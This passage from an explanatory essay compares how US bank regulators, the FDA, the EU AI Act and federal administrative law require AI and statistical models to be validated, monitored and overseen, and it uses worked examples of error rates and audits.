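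The regulators also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it seems, because rules they adopted in 2021, which SR 26-2 cites, already stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner therefore can't object just because a bank never compared predicted defaults with actual ones. The examiner would have to connect that failure to a more serious problem, such as reserves too small to cover likely losses.

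Some models face stricter rules. For example, a bank that uses its own model to set capital for trading risk has to count how often its losses exceed the model's estimate, as in the Basel traffic-light test. Most credit, fraud and marketing models face no equivalent requirement.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The regulators tell banks to rely on their general risk management for these tools and choose suitable controls. Ordinary machine-learning models remain covered, so banks have guidance on how to validate a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that summarises them.

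### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, so a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would count. Many researchers instead use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people.

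The bulletin contains a framework OCC examiners may use to review a bank's AI. It has 16 components, including data governance, testing, human oversight and outside vendors, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

Its central principle is that risk depends on what happens if a system fails, not on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can initiate payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated language model that only helps staff draft documents. The more harm an error could do, the more independent validation and human oversight a bank might need. This principle fits the evidence on thresholds and the consequences of errors better than a rule based on the type of technology would.

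According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, examiners may consider whether a bank's data are representative and whether its monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. They may also consider that a language model can give different answers to the same question and that its vendor may keep updating it. A validation result could be out of date within weeks, so a bank would need to know when the vendor changes the model and then retest it.

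The framework creates no new duties. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because knowing what examiners may ask gives them a reason to prepare answers. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, although it is not legally binding.

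### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). These banks hold a much smaller share of bank assets, because most of the largest banks have national charters. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents these agencies, released its own AI Supervisory Framework. The framework also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

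The state regulators' playbook contains questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and a way to sort AI uses by risk. It covers generative AI, which the federal guidance excludes, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

Examiners may start by asking where a bank uses AI. If the bank says it doesn't use any, PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) explains that they could still ask for lists of its software, vendors and approved tools, as well as records of recent changes to its systems. The bank's existing software may have gained AI features through an ordinary update, and some staff may have used chatbots without permission. These requests are modest compared with a test on independent data, but the bank has to know which models it has before anyone can validate them.

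### Should guidance for banks be binding?

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that a single standard would waste effort because banks use models in such different ways. The same model could decide mortgage applications at one bank and choose who sees an advertisement at another. If both banks had to run the same tests, the second would spend money testing a model that can do little damage, and might have less left for testing riskier ones. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, has called for lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

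Regulators have also indicated that generative AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, but banks still have to deal with the risks. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would hardly have applied to software that can make payments. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks that examiners already have some usable tools. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that supervisors were mostly gathering information and relying on existing frameworks. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI.

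Critics say the April guidance is too flexible. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that it leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI. The article cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, and copyright lawsuits have nothing to do with model validation.

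Some critics want more than clearer guidance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which decided to leave agentic AI out. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes a related request from the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and to escalate that criticism.

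The supporters are right that the amount of testing should depend on the use, but the bank need not decide everything else. An institution that over-trusts a model is likely to underestimate how much checking it needs, and under SR 26-2 its own assessment largely determines how much checking it does. For any model that decides many loans, a regulator could keep the flexibility and still require the bank to record every prediction and its outcome, and to set a tolerance for error before it sees the results. Examiners could then compare the model's errors with that tolerance, and the bank would still choose which model to use and how to build it.

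The argument about speed also applies more to detailed technical standards than to basic ones. Methods for testing language models will change, but a bank will always need to know how often a tool's answers are right.

### Medical devices in the United States

FDA guidance on AI is also non-binding, but it carries more weight than the banking guidance because most AI devices need the FDA's permission before sale. A developer that ignores the guidance risks a refusal or a long delay.

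Most AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the developer shows that a device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This can work well if there was strong evidence for the older device. But if the older device had been tested at only two hospitals, matching its performance would be little evidence that the new device works at a third hospital.

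In 2021, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep test data independent of training data, use data that represent the intended patients, and evaluate how well clinicians perform with the device. Guidance that the FDA published in draft in January 2025 describes the evidence it wants to see, including:

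- where the test data came from and how the developer kept them separate from the training data
- how the patients in the data compare with the intended patients, for example in age, sex, race and severity of disease
- how experts determined the right answer for each case
- results for important subgroups as well as overall, with confidence intervals

These recommendations cover many of the problems in earlier sections, including leakage and averages that hide poor performance in some groups. However, the developer still supplies the data. The FDA can question the data and ask for more, but it does not normally run the model on patients it chooses itself.

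The rules on monitoring are weaker. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days. This works reasonably well for a pacemaker that stops, but a diagnostic model can get worse without appearing to break. If its sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%, it misses twice as many cases, and each one may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The 2025 draft encourages developers to plan how they will monitor performance, but the FDA does not require such a plan for every AI device. In September 2025, it was still asking the public how best to measure performance in real use.

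A significant change to an approved model normally needs a new review, but in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if its sensitivity on a set of test images does not fall.

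Such a plan lets a developer correct a failing model quickly. But reusing the same test images every year risks adaptive overfitting, so a good plan would regularly add new ones.

### Software outside the FDA's rules

The FDA does not review some medical software, because a 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

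In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exclusion. It had expected exempt software to offer several options, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules against some products that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The exclusion substitutes a professional's review for the FDA's. That is reasonable for software that reminds a doctor of a published dosage, which anyone can look up, but harder to defend for software that makes a complicated prediction. In experiments, physicians often accepted wrong advice even when they could read the reasons for it. A hospital that buys exempt software should not assume that anyone outside the company has tested it.

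### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of the four regimes that makes representative test data a general legal requirement. This requirement applies to high-risk systems, including many that banks, employers and public agencies use to make decisions about people.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. In the Act, "validation data" are the cases a developer uses to tune a model, and "testing data" are the independent cases that most researchers would use to validate it. Developers, whom the Act calls "providers", must look for biases and gaps in the data. They can process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct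 bias, but only under strict conditions.

Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. But in the experiments on human review, awareness alone did little to stop clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations. An authority could ask for better evidence that oversight works, such as how often the overseers catch planted errors.

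Article 15 requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The system's instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Much will depend on which measures authorities accept, because accuracy alone can make a poor model look appropriate. The loan model in the first section was 91% accurate, but flagging nobody would have been 95% accurate.

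A provider cannot tell from phrases in the EU AI Act such as "sufficiently representative" whether it needs 50 positive cases from a group or 500. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make these requirements more precise. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act. The standards will therefore probably matter more in practice than the Act's wording.

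### Checks, access and penalties under the AI Act

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including credit scoring and benefit decisions, providers assess their own compliance before putting a system on the market. Other EU laws usually require an independent body to check AI in products such as medical devices. Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, monitor the system in use, and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. A bank's existing supervisor normally oversees its credit-scoring system.

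Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities much stronger rights to information than US bank examiners have under the model guidance. The authorities have full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train, tune and test the system, remotely where appropriate. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also see the documentation. If it is not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask for a technical test of the system.

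With this access, an authority could find duplicates between the training and test data, recalculate the reported accuracy and break it down by group. To learn how the system performs on people missing from the provider's data, it would need cases of its own. The Act does not require authorities to collect any, although general EU product safety law lets them obtain and test products.

If a system breaks the rules, an authority can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. Fines for violating the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure is the limit. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

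Articles 10, 14 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, largely because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Nobody yet knows how authorities will use their access to data or whether they will have the staff to analyse it.

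### Public agencies and the test of reasonableness

In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using any that does not meet the minimum requirements. High-impact AI includes tools that serve as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Each agency applies these rules to itself and can grant waivers.

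An outside check can come from the courts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. In his 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese asks what this means for an agency that relies on AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

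1. An agency can lawfully rely on an AI tool if it validates that the tool does what it is supposed to do.
2. If the tool performs the same specific task many times, the agency can compare its results with real outcomes or with decisions made by people.
3. Some decisions happen only once, so nobody can calculate how often the tool gets them right.
4. For those decisions, the agency has to do the analysis it would have done without AI, which means comparing the likely consequences of different options.

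Coglianese's main example of a one-off decision is the US limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. But the Environmental Protection Agency sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so there is no series of similar decisions to score the chatbot on. Coglianese concludes that the agency could not lawfully base a new limit on the recommendation alone.

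He also describes how Gemini, Google's AI, reported the winners of two college football games before either had begun, getting one right and the other wrong. Anyone who checked only the correct one might have been impressed. A track record needs many cases, and the tool must not have access to the answers or be able to make them up.

### Does the distinction hold?

Coglianese's distinction is useful because it makes us ask what evidence could show that a tool works before we ask how impressive the tool is. The distinction is harder to apply than it looks, even for repeatable tasks.

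Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag 2,000 of 100,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 600 of them. The agency now knows the model's success rate on flagged claims is 30%, which may look good compared with caseworkers' earlier results, but it has learned nothing about the other 98,000 claims. If it audits 1,000 of those at random and finds fraud in 20, it can estimate that the model missed about 1,960 fraudulent claims and caught only 23% of the total. With an audit of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 17% and 32%. Repeating a task therefore doesn't automatically produce a track record, and the agency may have to pay for random audits to get one.

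Coglianese goes further and says that refusing to use a tool shown to be better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. That seems too strong if "better" refers to an average. For example, caseworkers might decide 80% of claims correctly in every group, while a model gets 90% right for claimants without a disability but only 70% for the tenth of claimants who have one. The model is better overall, at 88%, but the agency would have a good reason not to use it for disabled claimants.

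One-off decisions often contain questions that can be tested. The ozone decision depends partly on forecasts of pollution, illness and the cost of compliance. An agency could have a model forecast the costs of 20 earlier rules and compare the forecasts with what companies eventually spent. This would be weak evidence, because 16 good forecasts out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 58% to 92%. The actual costs may also have been in a language model's training data. The test would still be better than none, and the agency could use the forecasts as one part of its analysis.

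Testing forecasts cannot settle the rest of the decision. Two officials could agree on exactly how many people would fall ill at 60 and at 70 parts per billion but choose different limits because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable or what costs are reasonable. Coglianese is clearly right that an agency has to give its own reasons for this part of the decision.

Repeatable tasks also involve the same kind of judgment. Someone at the benefits agency has to decide how many honest claimants it may wrongly investigate for each fraud it catches. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an AI tool repeated one classification thousands of times, but people made the decision, once, to treat contracts that did not directly support patient care as candidates for cancellation. A perfect record at classifying contracts would not have justified that decision. So it is better to apply Coglianese's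 distinction to each part of a decision than to the decision as a whole.

Coglianese expects courts to stop agencies from relying too heavily on general-purpose AI. But courts can intervene only when someone with the right to sue learns that an agency used it. A person whose benefits stop may never find out that a model flagged the claim. A company that loses a federal contract may know, but the government can usually end contracts for its own convenience, so proving that the reasoning was poor may not help. Even when a case reaches a judge, the court mostly examines the agency's explanation and supporting records. If the agency never collected the outcomes that would reveal the model's errors, the court can object to the gap but can't provide the missing data itself.
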